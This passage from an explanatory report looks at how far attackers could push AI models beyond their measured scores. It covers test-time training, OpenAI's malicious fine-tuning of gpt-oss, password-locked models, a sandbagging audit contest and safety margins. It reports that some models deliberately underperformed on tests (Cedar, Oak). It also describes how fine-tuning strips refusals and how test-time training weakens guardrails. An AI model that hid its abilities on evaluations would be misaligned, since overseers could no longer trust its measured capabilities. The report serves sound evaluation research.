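|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
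| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| GPU code, TriMul (microseconds, H100) | Lower | 1,371 | none | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| GPU code, MLA-Decode (microseconds, first test machine) | Lower | 1,654 | none | 2,286 | 1,669 |
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 39 | Higher | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
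| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 58 | Higher | 847,674,723 | 848,373,282 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
| Removing noise from gene-activity data (first dataset) | Higher | 0.64 | none | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The two mathematical records improve known bounds by small amounts, and anyone can check them by evaluating the solutions. TTT-Discover didn't set a record on the second autocorrelation inequality, and on two circle-packing problems it only matched the best known results. The contest programs would have come first, but in Contest 39 the search began with an earlier AI system's program that would have placed fifth.

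Both GPU problems, which involve code for the processors used for AI, come from public competitions. On the H100, TTT-Discover's TriMul program was 15% faster than the best human entry. On the older A100, it took less than half as long as the best human entry, although the training had measured speed only on H100s. A program found in one expensive run can therefore be useful on other hardware to people without access to the trained model. On MLA-Decode, TTT-Discover didn't beat the best human entry.

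The biology result is a better score for a data-cleaning program and involved no laboratory work. Training used one dataset and the final test used two others, so the program hadn't just memorised its training data. On the second test dataset, it scored 0.73, compared with 0.64 for the established method. Eric Sun, a professor who reviewed the work, cautioned that a better score may not lead to new biological insight.

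### How much the weight updates added

TTT-Discover beat 25,600 independent attempts on every problem where Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared them. On TriMul, the best independent attempt took more than four times as long to run as TTT-Discover's solution. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weight updates, because the independent attempts also couldn't build on earlier solutions.

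A second set of tests on TriMul separated the two. It used the researchers' own timing system, which gave slightly different figures from the competition's:

| | Every attempt starts from scratch | Attempts extend earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 5,352 microseconds | 2,061 microseconds |
| Updated weights | 5,274 microseconds | 1,203 microseconds |

Weight updates made almost no difference when each attempt started from scratch. Combined with reuse of earlier solutions, they cut the running time by 42%, from slower than the best human program to faster. The objective also mattered, since training on the average score with the same reuse rule reached only 1,986 microseconds, hardly better than frozen weights. An evaluator who sees no improvement from standard reinforcement learning could therefore underestimate what a better-designed method would achieve.

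The comparisons matched the number of attempts but not the total computation, and training uses a lot of it. In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both attempts and computation. They kept the search procedure from TTT-Discover but replaced the weight updates with written notes. Every few steps, the model recorded practical lessons from failures and reusable ideas from changes that had raised the score, then used these notes to guide new attempts.

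The notes did better than the updates on all five mathematical tasks. These are the results with gpt-oss-120b:

| Method, all with reuse of earlier solutions | Erdős (lower is better) | First autocorrelation (lower) | Second autocorrelation (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 0.380945 | 1.505966 | 0.953682 |
| Weight updates | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |
| Frozen weights with written notes | 0.380862 | 1.502745 | 0.960784 |

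With a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, using the notes took 83–85% less computation than updating the weights. Combining the notes with weight updates gave worse results than the notes alone on both tasks that Liu and colleagues tried.

They took the scores for weight updates from the original papers instead of rerunning them, so luck may explain some of these small differences. They also tested only mathematics, not GPU code, where Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured a large benefit from updates. Still, the result weakens the assumption that an actor without the weights can't reach the same ceiling. A customer of a hosted model can keep written notes, and the hosted model may be stronger than any open model the customer could train.

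*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small model that suggests high-level changes, while a much larger model writes the solutions. In principle, an actor could train the small model on their own hardware and pay for access to the large one. An evaluator would then have to consider weight updates even for a closed model whose weights cannot be stolen.

### Tokens, steps and cost

Yuksekgonul and colleagues estimate that a full run costs about $500 per problem on Tinker, a commercial training service, assuming an average of 16,000 generated tokens per attempt. The total is:

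25,600 × 16,000 = 409.6 million tokens

The prompts add about 77 million tokens. The generated text alone is eight times the 50 million tokens that AISI allowed per attempt in its hacking tests. With 50 million generated tokens, TTT-Discover would stop after six of its 50 steps. The difference may be larger than eightfold, because an agent's token count can include tokens counted again each time the agent rereads its own history.

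Even so, most of the actors considered so far could afford $500. At that price for each of the 100 tasks in the invented hacking test, the total would be $50,000, close to the $60,000 assumed for training on each task. The actor needn't own any hardware, since the training service runs the open model on its own computers.

More training steps don't always help. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) tested updates on code generation with only 320 attempts and found that one or two steps worked best. The paper suggests that training levels off quickly when most attempts receive an informative score, while a search with few rewards may need many more steps. The two studies also used different training methods, so this explanation is untested. An evaluator should try several step counts instead of copying either setting.

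### Why pass-or-fail tasks are harder

TTT-Discover currently works only with continuous scores, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge. A program's running time is such a score and can show which of two working programs is better, but a captured flag shows only whether an attack succeeded.

The model cannot learn from its scores until an attempt succeeds. The training formula divides e<sup>βR</sup> for each attempt, where R is its score, by the average of e<sup>βR</sup> across attempts, then subtracts 1. If all 64 attempts fail and score zero, the result is zero for every attempt. Once an attempt succeeds, an attacker with a single target may not need any more training.

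One way round this is for the scoring program to give credit for any partial progress it can detect reliably. Another is to train on easier or related tasks. AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, generated easier versions of each problem and trained on those first. *Learning on the Job* trains on the most relevant tasks from an existing collection. A hacker might similarly practise on weakened copies of a target or on older flaws in related software.

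Training also makes more sense if the actor has to succeed repeatedly. An attack that works on one attempt in fifty gives the model something to learn from, and making it reliable could be valuable. But pass-or-fail rewards can be unstable even when they are accurate. Chen and colleagues describe code research in which success rates climbed during training and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero. Evaluators should therefore save the model at regular intervals and use the best version, as an attacker would.

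### Which dangerous tasks meet the conditions

A search found no published measurements of per-task weight updates on dangerous capability tests. Chen and colleagues counted 87 papers on test-time training in a targeted search, but they describe measurement suitable for governance as the field's least studied area. Any estimate for dangerous tasks therefore depends on how closely those tasks resemble the ones researchers have tested.

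| Task | Automatic, graded score? | Thousands of cheap attempts? |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up software for AI training | Yes, the running time | Yes |
| Making an unreliable software exploit work more often | Yes, the success rate over repeated runs | Yes, on a copy of the software |
| Finding the first exploit for a hardened program | Partly, since signs of progress can mislead | Yes, on a copy |
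| Breaking into a live company network | Rarely, since the attacker can't see how much remains | No, because failures may alert defenders |
| Making a biological procedure work in a laboratory | Rarely, and results may take weeks | No |

The closest match is AI self-improvement, because writing faster GPU code is real AI development work and TTT-Discover beat the best human competitors at it. This doesn't show that a model could run a research programme. The competition's organisers said the TriMul program used a strategy similar to the best human solutions but executed it better. They also warned that its lower-precision numbers could cause problems in full workloads that the competition's score didn't capture.

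In hacking, there is good reason to expect a gain from weight updates when an attacker can run short attempts against a copy of the target and the results vary in quality. The size of the gain is unknown, but it could be small for a strong model that already uses written notes well, or large for an open model facing unusual software.

Long attacks are much more expensive to train on. At the average of $10 that AISI reported for its hacking runs, 25,600 attempts would cost $256,000, not counting the weight updates. The actor would also need 512 copies of the target network to run each batch at once. A state could pay for this, but the criminal group with $50,000 could not. Each attempt in TTT-Discover had to fit in about 33,000 tokens, so its results provide little evidence about training on attacks that take many hours.

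Biology is the weakest match for this method. A computer simulation could return graded scores quickly, but training could reward solutions that wouldn't work in a laboratory, as with graded protocols in a feedback loop.

### Running the test

An evaluator should begin with tasks that meet the conditions and include some that don't, since a lack of improvement on pass-or-fail tasks is weak evidence about graded ones. As with feedback loops, the score used in training should contain only information that the actor could obtain. In The Last Ones, for example, the score should exclude the number of completed steps, because a real attacker wouldn't know it.

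Each task then needs at least four runs at the same total cost:

1. Independent attempts with frozen weights.
2. Attempts that extend earlier solutions, also with frozen weights.
3. The same search with written notes.
4. The same search with weight updates.

The highest result is the best estimate of the ceiling for an actor who can use all four methods. The difference between the fourth run and the better of the second and third shows how much access to the weights adds at that cost. If this difference is close to zero on a wide range of tasks, the evaluator has some reason to treat hosted and open versions of the model alike for this kind of adaptation. Repeating the runs matters because a search for the single best solution depends heavily on luck.

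Test-time training can also weaken a model's refusals, according to *Test-Time Training Undermines Existing Safety Guardrails*, so all four runs should start from a non-refusing version.

The evaluator should also save each adapter and try it on other targets. Zuo and colleagues found that training on one benchmark improved scores on the others, so an update made for one target may help with the next, which would reduce the compute needed per target.

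An outside evaluator without a closed model's weights can run only the first three tests on it. They could run all four on a strong open model and use the extra gain from weight updates as a rough guide to the closed one. But the main published experiments use models with 1 billion to 120 billion weights, and nobody has shown that the gain stays the same for larger and more capable systems. The developer can run the fourth test directly, and should do so if its estimate has to cover theft of the model.

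## Testing with fine-tuning in the dangerous domain

An actor who has a model's weights can fine-tune it once for a whole field, such as virology or hacking, instead of training it afresh for every target. A developer can most directly find out what the resulting model could do by doing the fine-tuning itself and testing the model. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b before releasing the model's weights in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* and call the method malicious fine-tuning.

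*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls this kind of test a necessary step before an open-weight release. It also lists other things people can do to released weights, such as editing them directly or merging them with another model's. Even a thorough fine-tuning test therefore covers only part of what an attacker could try.

### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect data on harmful tasks and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They also assumed that this attacker couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. That assumption is about skill as much as money, because training gpt-oss-120b would also cost a seven-figure sum. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the training took 2.1 million hours on H100 processors,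 which comes to about $6 million at $3 an hour.

OpenAI simulated this attacker using its own best reinforcement learning methods, which few criminals could match. It trained the model in two stages and reported them separately. The first stage rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero while preserving its general ability. The second stage trained one copy for biology and another for hacking, both with access to tools.

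The separate scores mattered most on one biology test, where the released model scored zero simply because it refused to answer.

The study compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open models. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High level in both fields, though close to it in biology. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss did no better than o3, OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss was below High too. The three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, showed what attackers could already download.

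### Biology: most of the gain came from lost refusals and web access

OpenAI's four main biology tests compare models with experts who hold PhDs or work in the field:

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about creating biological threats | about 20% | Above the experts (the released model scored zero) |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 63% for a strong expert; 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
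| ProtocolQA, on finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench, on errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below |

A "strong expert" here is one at the 80th percentile. The fine-tuned model could produce a great deal of knowledge in writing, but it was worse than specialists at working out why an experiment had failed, even after OpenAI added training data aimed at this weakness.

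Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to web browsing. An attacker needs much less than a seven-figure budget for either, so actors with far less money could have reached most of the ceiling that OpenAI measured.

Compared with o3, the fine-tuned model was one point better on the multiple-choice test and worse on the other three. The model card puts o3 first on every test where it names a leader, including the multiple-choice one. The two documents report results for slightly different versions of gpt-oss, and a one-point difference is too small to mean much. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

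The three open models scored close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss, except on TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss was clearly ahead even before fine-tuning. On the long written answers, all three were within the margin of error of the fine-tuned model, and Kimi K2 matched it on the multiple-choice test.

OpenAI also tried majority voting on the multiple-choice test. It made no difference, probably because voting can't supply an obscure laboratory fact that the model never learned. But a result from a single multiple-choice test is weak evidence of what extra computation would do for a model that spends hours searching the literature.

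### Hacking: almost no gain

OpenAI trained the hacking version on 264 practice challenges, then tested it on a separate set written for professionals. It counted a challenge as solved if at least one of twelve attempts succeeded. The training raised the score by less than the margin of error and left the model 3 points below o3. OpenAI also tested the models on five small simulated networks, four of them rated easy. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss broke into any of them unaided.

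Wallace and colleagues looked into why the training had done so little. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing hardly helped either, because the model didn't try it in 74% of runs and found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from mistakes unrelated to hacking knowledge, such as wasting time on slow commands, misreading the output of tools, giving up on promising approaches or guessing at an answer. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on the general skills needed to avoid such mistakes, and a few hundred hacking exercises didn't fix the weaknesses that remained.

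Three other approaches added no more than four points each: training on a stronger model's successful attempts, letting the model choose among several possible next steps, and allowing more attempts. For the last of these, Wallace and colleagues also estimated how far sheer persistence could go. They fitted this curve to the results:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>m</sup>, where m = k<sup>α</sup>

Here k is the number of attempts, p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and α adjusts for similarity between attempts. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and with p at 5%, a hundred attempts have a 99.4% chance of at least one success. If α is 0.5, a hundred attempts are equivalent to ten independent ones, and the chance falls to 40%.

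They estimated from the fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought this might be practical for someone privately searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker who has to go unnoticed on a live system. Money is less of an obstacle, since 367 attempts would cost $3,670 at the $10 average that AISI reported for its own hacking runs.

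This result is out of date, though not because of a flaw in the experiment. Fine-tuning didn't help because the model was poor at long tasks in general, and open models have since improved at these. By July 2026, Kimi K3 could occasionally complete The Last Ones. A model that can already get through most of an attack may gain much more from practice on the steps where it fails, or it may gain less if its developer has already trained it on similar exercises. We can't tell which from the 2025 study.

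### What the OpenAI study leaves open

Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the three rival open models, so they compared gpt-oss at its most dangerous with the others more or less as released. This exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already get, which makes OpenAI's claim of a small added risk more believable. But they didn't measure the capability ceilings of the other three models.

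Small added risks can also accumulate. If each new open model is only 3 points better than the last, every release looks harmless by comparison, but after ten releases the best open model is 30 points better. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend judging the absolute level of risk as well.

The claim that gpt-oss was below High in absolute terms is harder to check. METR (2025) reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI adopted. By METR's count, OpenAI fully carried out all but one of the six that METR had marked as urgent. The exception was to publish clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them.

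The missing criteria matter because the assessment relies so heavily on the comparison with o3. METR noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. Much of the assessment therefore depended on one test of 108 questions, on which a score near 40% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. One reviewer suggested dropping ProtocolQA because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, reasoning that nothing else measured the same skill, and added TroubleshootingBench, on which o3 also scored below the experts.

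OpenAI asked METR only for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 working days, and it had the right to approve METR's published account of the review. METR also didn't consider actors richer than the one OpenAI had assumed. It gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for legitimate research and then publishes the new weights. A malicious actor could download those weights without paying for the training.

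OpenAI left AI self-improvement out of the fine-tuning, reasoning that a little extra training was unlikely to raise those abilities much. Five months after the release, TTT-Discover used the same model to produce its winning GPU code, with a method that didn't exist when OpenAI made that judgement. This result is still far below High in this area, which OpenAI defines as equivalent to giving each of its researchers a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

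Wallace and colleagues give other reasons their results may fall below the ceiling. Their hacking data contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, their scaffolds were simple, and they didn't add back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Replications on newer models are hard to find, so the study's numbers remain the main public evidence, though the question has changed a good deal since.

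### Models trained to hide a skill

When fine-tuning produces no improvement, the evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the fine-tuning failed to bring it out. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by building models whose hidden ability they already knew.

Researchers, several of them at the nonprofit Redwood Research, trained a capable model to perform at its full ability only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, it imitated a much weaker model. For example, a model with 7 billion weights learned to write code as badly as one with 1 billion. The researchers then fine-tuned these password-locked models without using the password. Since they could unlock the models with the password, they knew exactly how much ability there was to recover.

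| Task | Problems | Good demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | Often one |
| Competition mathematics | 12,500 | Often one |
| Explaining errors in programs | 3,726 | Few, but the model never fully recovered |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 15,439 | A few hundred |

A multiple-choice answer is one letter, so it is easy to memorise and contains much less information than a single worked solution to a programming problem, which is long and shows the model what kind of effort to make.

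Training a model on demonstrations from one locked subject often unlocked others. When Greenblatt and colleagues locked a model in both mathematics and programming, training it on one restored its performance in the other, even if each had its own password. Training on a subject that had never been locked worked poorly.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, describes a contest to detect sandbagging, which means hiding one's ability in a test. One team prepared five models, two of which secretly underperformed, and a second team had to find those two. Both were based on a Llama model with 70 billion weights. One, called Cedar, underperformed on many tests, and the other, Oak, only on a set of hacking challenges.

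The second team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary the prompts and inspect the models' internal activity, and it classified one of the five models correctly. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also fine-tune the models, and it ended with two correct, fewer than guessing would get on average.

Removing the underperformance was much easier than detecting it. One correct demonstration of a task from a stronger model was enough to restore the full performance of both Cedar and Oak. For Oak, the researchers learned this only after the contest, because the second team ran out of time to train on tasks that involve tools.

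The same training also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, in one case by 10 points on a science test, so it was a poor way to detect sandbagging. This flaw hardly matters when estimating a ceiling. If a score rises by 10 points after one demonstration, the original score was 10 points too low, whether the model was sandbagging or had only misunderstood the task.

The task the demonstration comes from does matter. Training Cedar on a science question raised its hacking score by 17%, but nothing the researchers tried on other tasks improved Oak's hacking. An evaluator who fine-tunes only on harmless science to avoid dangerous material could therefore miss an ability that a model hides selectively.

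Training the models to stop refusing didn't work either. Refusals fell to almost zero, but scores on most of the tests dropped. Earlier studies had unlocked hidden abilities this way, but often with training data much closer to the test. Evaluators rely on "helpful-only" models to measure capability ceilings, yet these models can still underperform on the relevant tests. OpenAI's study went further by training on the dangerous domains themselves.

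### How fine-tuning can miss an ability

**Poor demonstrations** limit how much ability fine-tuning can recover, even with more data. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model. The locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often fell well short of what they could do with the password, however many answers they saw. The researchers note that Anthropic tested Claude 3 in 2024 by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, which weakens any conclusion that Claude 3 lacked an ability. The problem will get worse as models overtake the people and older models that write the demonstrations.

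Good demonstrations can also fail if they don't suit the model. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a stronger model's successful hacking attempts, gpt-oss's score didn't improve, even after it had reworded the attempts in its own style. Taylor and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason at length develop their own ways of reasoning, which copying another model may disrupt.

A shortage of fine-tuning data matters less when the model already has the skill. But the password-locked models had learned to perform badly in a short round of training at the end, and training like that may be easy to undo. To check, Greenblatt and colleagues built small models that were locked from the start of their training. These took two to four times as many examples to unlock, which was still not many.

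Reinforcement learning can fail here if the model has no successes to reinforce, as in test-time training on pass-or-fail tasks. In one of their methods, Greenblatt and colleagues ran 50 rounds of 640 attempts, or 32,000 in all. Over that many attempts, a model that shows its hidden skill once in a thousand tries would succeed about 32 times, but one that shows it once in a million would have only a 3% chance of succeeding at all. Locked models recovered most of their programming ability this way but did worse at mathematics, where the weak model they were imitating almost never found a correct answer. Training on mediocre demonstrations before reinforcement learning often worked in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone.

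Fine-tuning can also raise a model's score without making it more capable. In the contest, most models won nearly every game of tic-tac-toe after training on a single game. Their opponent always made the same moves, so they could win by repeating the sequence they had seen. As with feedback loops, the evaluator needs held-out tasks to detect this.

None of the models in these experiments chose to hide its ability. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a password is a simple rule, and that real models may underperform for more complicated reasons or hold the skill in a form that is harder to bring out with training. Taylor and colleagues add that a model with its own aims might resist the training. Both groups therefore have better evidence about accidental underperformance than about deliberate deception.

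Even a perfect result with password-locked models would show only that fine-tuning can recover an ability that the right prompt would have revealed, not how much a good scaffold, better tools or a very large training run would add. An evaluator who has fine-tuned well can be more confident about what the model could already do, but still has to run the other tests to estimate the ceiling.

### Testing the fine-tuning on a known case

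Password-locked models are useful for checking an evaluator's own methods, which is what Greenblatt and colleagues built them for. The evaluator can take a copy of the model under test, lock a skill that resembles the dangerous one but is safe to work with, and hand the copy to the fine-tuning team without the password. The share of the hidden ability that the team recovers is:

recovery = (score after fine-tuning − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

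Suppose the copy solves 20% of a set of old hacking exercises when locked and 60% with the password. If the team raises the locked score to 54%, it has recovered 34 of the 40 missing points, or 85%. If the same team then finds no improvement on the real dangerous tasks, that is some evidence that there is little to find. Had the team reached only 30%, a recovery of 25%, the same result would be very weak evidence.

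The figure can exceed 100%. Oak gained 13 points from its password but 35 from a single demonstration, a recovery of about 270%. In such cases, the training has added something new or fixed an unrelated weakness, so the evaluator shouldn't describe the whole gain as hidden ability.

A high recovery is a minimum requirement, since these locks are probably easier to undo than whatever holds back a real model. The check also needs to use the method planned for the real test. A team that unlocks the copy with excellent demonstrations hasn't shown that its reinforcement learning would work, and for many dangerous tasks it won't have such demonstrations.

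### Whether removing dangerous data lowers the ceiling

If fine-tuning can bring back almost anything a model has learned, a developer might try to keep the model from learning dangerous material at all. Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns from an enormous amount of text. Developers can filter the dangerous material out of that text. Training a finished model to forget something often only hides the ability, according to Greenblatt and colleagues.

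OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's pretraining text for harmful content, especially on biological hazards, and roughly halved several collections of biology-related data. To test whether this had an effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model that performs about as well on general benchmarks and whose biology data OpenAI hadn't halved. They removed the refusals from both models in the same way. If the reduction had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse on biology than its general ability would predict, but it didn't.

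This may be because a model can learn nearly as much from half of a large collection as from all of it, particularly if the texts overlap. The model may also infer much from ordinary biology that no filter would remove. And the comparison wasn't controlled, since gpt-oss and o4-mini differ in more than their biology data. The result is evidence against relying on a mild reduction, but it is only weak evidence about the effect of removing a subject completely.

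Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might not gain much by restoring the filtered documents, since their absence had made so little difference. But they also say that restoring them could raise the ceiling beyond what they measured, because many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. They didn't test restoring the documents. They also cite *Deep Ignorance* (2025), whose subtitle makes the much stronger claim that filtering "builds tamper-resistant safeguards" into open models.

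*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* finds that existing safeguards typically fail against the full range of changes people can make to a model's weights. It treats resistance to tampering as one of the main unsolved problems for open models.

Filtering also works better against some actors than others, because a model that wasn't trained on a dangerous procedure may still find it online if its user lets it browse. Browsing was one of the two things that helped gpt-oss most in biology. Filtering should do more against dangers that depend on rare facts than against those that depend on general skill. Hacking, for example, uses much of the same understanding of software that a model needs to program well.

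The way to find out whether filtering lowers the ceiling or only delays an attacker is to fine-tune the filtered model and see how quickly the ability returns. Ideally, the developer would give the same training to a version that had read everything. These invented scores show what the result might look like:

| Spent on fine-tuning | Unfiltered model | Filtered model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
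| Nothing | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| $10,000 | 54% | 42% | 12 points |
| $100,000 | 57% | 56% | 1 point |

In this example, filtering lowers the ceiling considerably for someone with $10,000 to spend but hardly at all for someone with $100,000. If the capability threshold were 50%, the filtered model would score well below it both as released and after $10,000 of fine-tuning.

With open weights, though, the $10,000 actor may not have to pay for the rest. People already publish versions of open models with the refusals removed, and someone who restores an ability that data filtering removed can publish that model too. The relevant budget is then that of the richest person willing to share the result.

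## Setting a safety margin above the measured score

An evaluator who has run long attempts, feedback loops, weight updates and fine-tuning has still tried only some of what an attacker could. A safety margin covers the rest by leaving a gap between the measured score and the capability threshold. If the threshold is 40% and the margin is 15 points, the developer must treat the model as having crossed the threshold once it scores 25%.

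The margin has to allow for chance variation in the test, for adaptations that the specified actor has the resources to make but the evaluator didn't try, and for methods that people will invent while the model is still in use. Evaluators can estimate the first allowance statistically, but the other two are forecasts based on little evidence.

### What to measure the margin in

| Unit | Example of a margin | Main weakness |
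|---|---|---|
| Score points | Act at 25% when the threshold is 40% | Ten points may be a small improvement on one test and a huge one on another |
| Training compute | Act if a model trained with ten times the compute would cross the threshold | Needs scores from several similar models of different sizes |
| Months of progress | Act if the models expected within nine months would cross it | Depends on a forecast of how fast models improve |
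| Task difficulty | Act when the model completes 4-hour tasks, if the dangerous ones take a skilled person 20 hours | Human working time is a rough guide to what a model finds hard |

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) recommended such a margin, which they call a safety buffer, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They suggested lowering the pass mark as a practical way to build one. For example, Anthropic at the time counted a task as passed if its model succeeded one time in ten.

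In 2024, METR proposed a margin based on task difficulty. It thought a model with a time horizon under one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold increase in scale. The best models passed one hour long ago, at least in hacking, where AISI estimated in July 2026 that their horizon was about 14 hours.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Points on a mathematics test can't be compared directly with points on a hacking test, so Davidson and colleagues converted improvements into training compute. An enhancement's compute-equivalent gain is how many times more training compute would have produced the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

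1. Measure the score *p* of a model trained with compute C.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the new score *p*\*.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that would have produced *p*\* without the enhancement.
4. Divide: compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

In one of their cases, researchers had a second model choose the best of many solutions to a mathematics problem. They improved that second model by having people grade every step of its training examples instead of only the final answer, and accuracy rose by 8 points. On the same benchmark, about 200 times more training compute had raised accuracy by 20 points. If accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the gain is:

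200<sup>8/20</sup> ≈ 8

Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues examined improved performance as much as using more than 5 times the training compute would, and some as much as using more than 20 times. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that had learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. Epoch AI's summary of the study describes some gains as equivalent to 5 to 20 times more compute at less than 1% of the cost. That cost covers any extra training, but some enhancements also made each answer about 100 times more expensive to produce.

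Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They relied on published papers, whose authors tend to choose benchmarks that favor their methods. A compute-equivalent gain can also look enormous because extra training barely helps on that benchmark. The measure doesn't work well for agents, because a bare model that can't run commands will fail to break into a network however much compute went into training it. It therefore works worst on the long hacking tasks where evaluators most need a margin.

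### METR's smaller estimate

In 2024, METR measured how much it could improve a model beyond what its developer had already achieved. It used 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering research questions. With a simple scaffold, GPT-4 straight from pretraining completed 5% of them. OpenAI's post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, raised this to 30% with the same scaffold. This gain was about as large as the one from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

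METR then added better tools and prompts. It also trained another model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight possible actions at every step. The success rate rose to 38%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

The two studies are compatible. Davidson and colleagues mostly measured gains from a bare starting point, whereas a developer testing a finished model already has many of those gains. The margin has to cover the gains that remain, and METR's result tentatively suggests that modest extra effort doesn't bring a dramatic improvement.

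METR's result doesn't suggest a margin of zero, though. Each score had a 6-point margin of error. If the errors were independent, the 8-point gain could have been anywhere from zero to about 16 points, and a cautious evaluator would use the upper end. METR also had no access to the weights, and its tasks weren't chosen to be dangerous. It expected that substantial improvement was still possible.

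Both studies are now out of date. Models now come with step-by-step reasoning and tool use, which were add-ons in 2023. METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, while the hacking agents that AISI tested in 2026 were still improving at 50 million.

### Newer estimates

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimated how much models gained from being trained to reason at length and given time to do so. OpenAI's o1 did as well on graduate-level science questions as GPT-4o would have done with about 9 times the training compute. Estimates across several pairs of models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of 10. In Anthropic's models, the extra training and the longer thinking contributed about equally. Epoch AI calls these numbers highly uncertain, partly because it had to guess which older model each reasoning model came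 from.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked instead at how high models score once many different people have worked on them. They collected scores for about 7,000 models on six benchmarks and, for each amount of pretraining compute, estimated the score that 98% of post-trained models stay below. Curves fitted to older models still fit newer ones well on four of the benchmarks, but in mathematics the newer models kept exceeding the curve.

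Zhang and colleagues also found that raw models were already close to the curve on tests of knowledge but far below it in mathematics and in following instructions. This is a reason to add a smaller margin for post-training where a danger depends mainly on recalling facts, and a larger one where it depends on long reasoning. The curve isn't a ceiling, because about 2% of models score above it by design, and a model adapted by an attacker with an unusual method could be among them. Also, none of the six benchmarks measures a dangerous ability.

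The rate at which enhancements will improve the same weights over time is even less certain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) mentions a "purported" gain equivalent to tripling training compute each year. At that rate, a hosted model that the developer will retest in three months needs an allowance of about 1.3 times its training compute, and an open model that people will use for three years needs 27 times. On the mathematics benchmark where 200 times more compute added 20 points, those allowances would add about 1 point and 12 points.

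Eli and Joel attempted a proper forecast for SaferAI, but they arrived at only very rough rates and concluded that the existing data was insufficient. They wanted experiments that measure how enhancements combine, and that test dangerous capabilities directly instead of average benchmarks. Such experiments would help evaluators more than another survey of published gains.

Converting compute into months needs an assumed rate of progress:

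months = 12 × log(gain) / log(yearly rate)

An older estimate is that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an enhancement that matches a tenfold increase in compute is equivalent to 25 months of progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the yearly factor at 16 to 60 once post-training is included, which reduces the 25 months to between 7 and 10. These rates compare new models with old ones, so they can be used to estimate how far ahead of schedule an enhancement puts a model, but not how quickly people will improve existing weights.

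### Extrapolating a token curve

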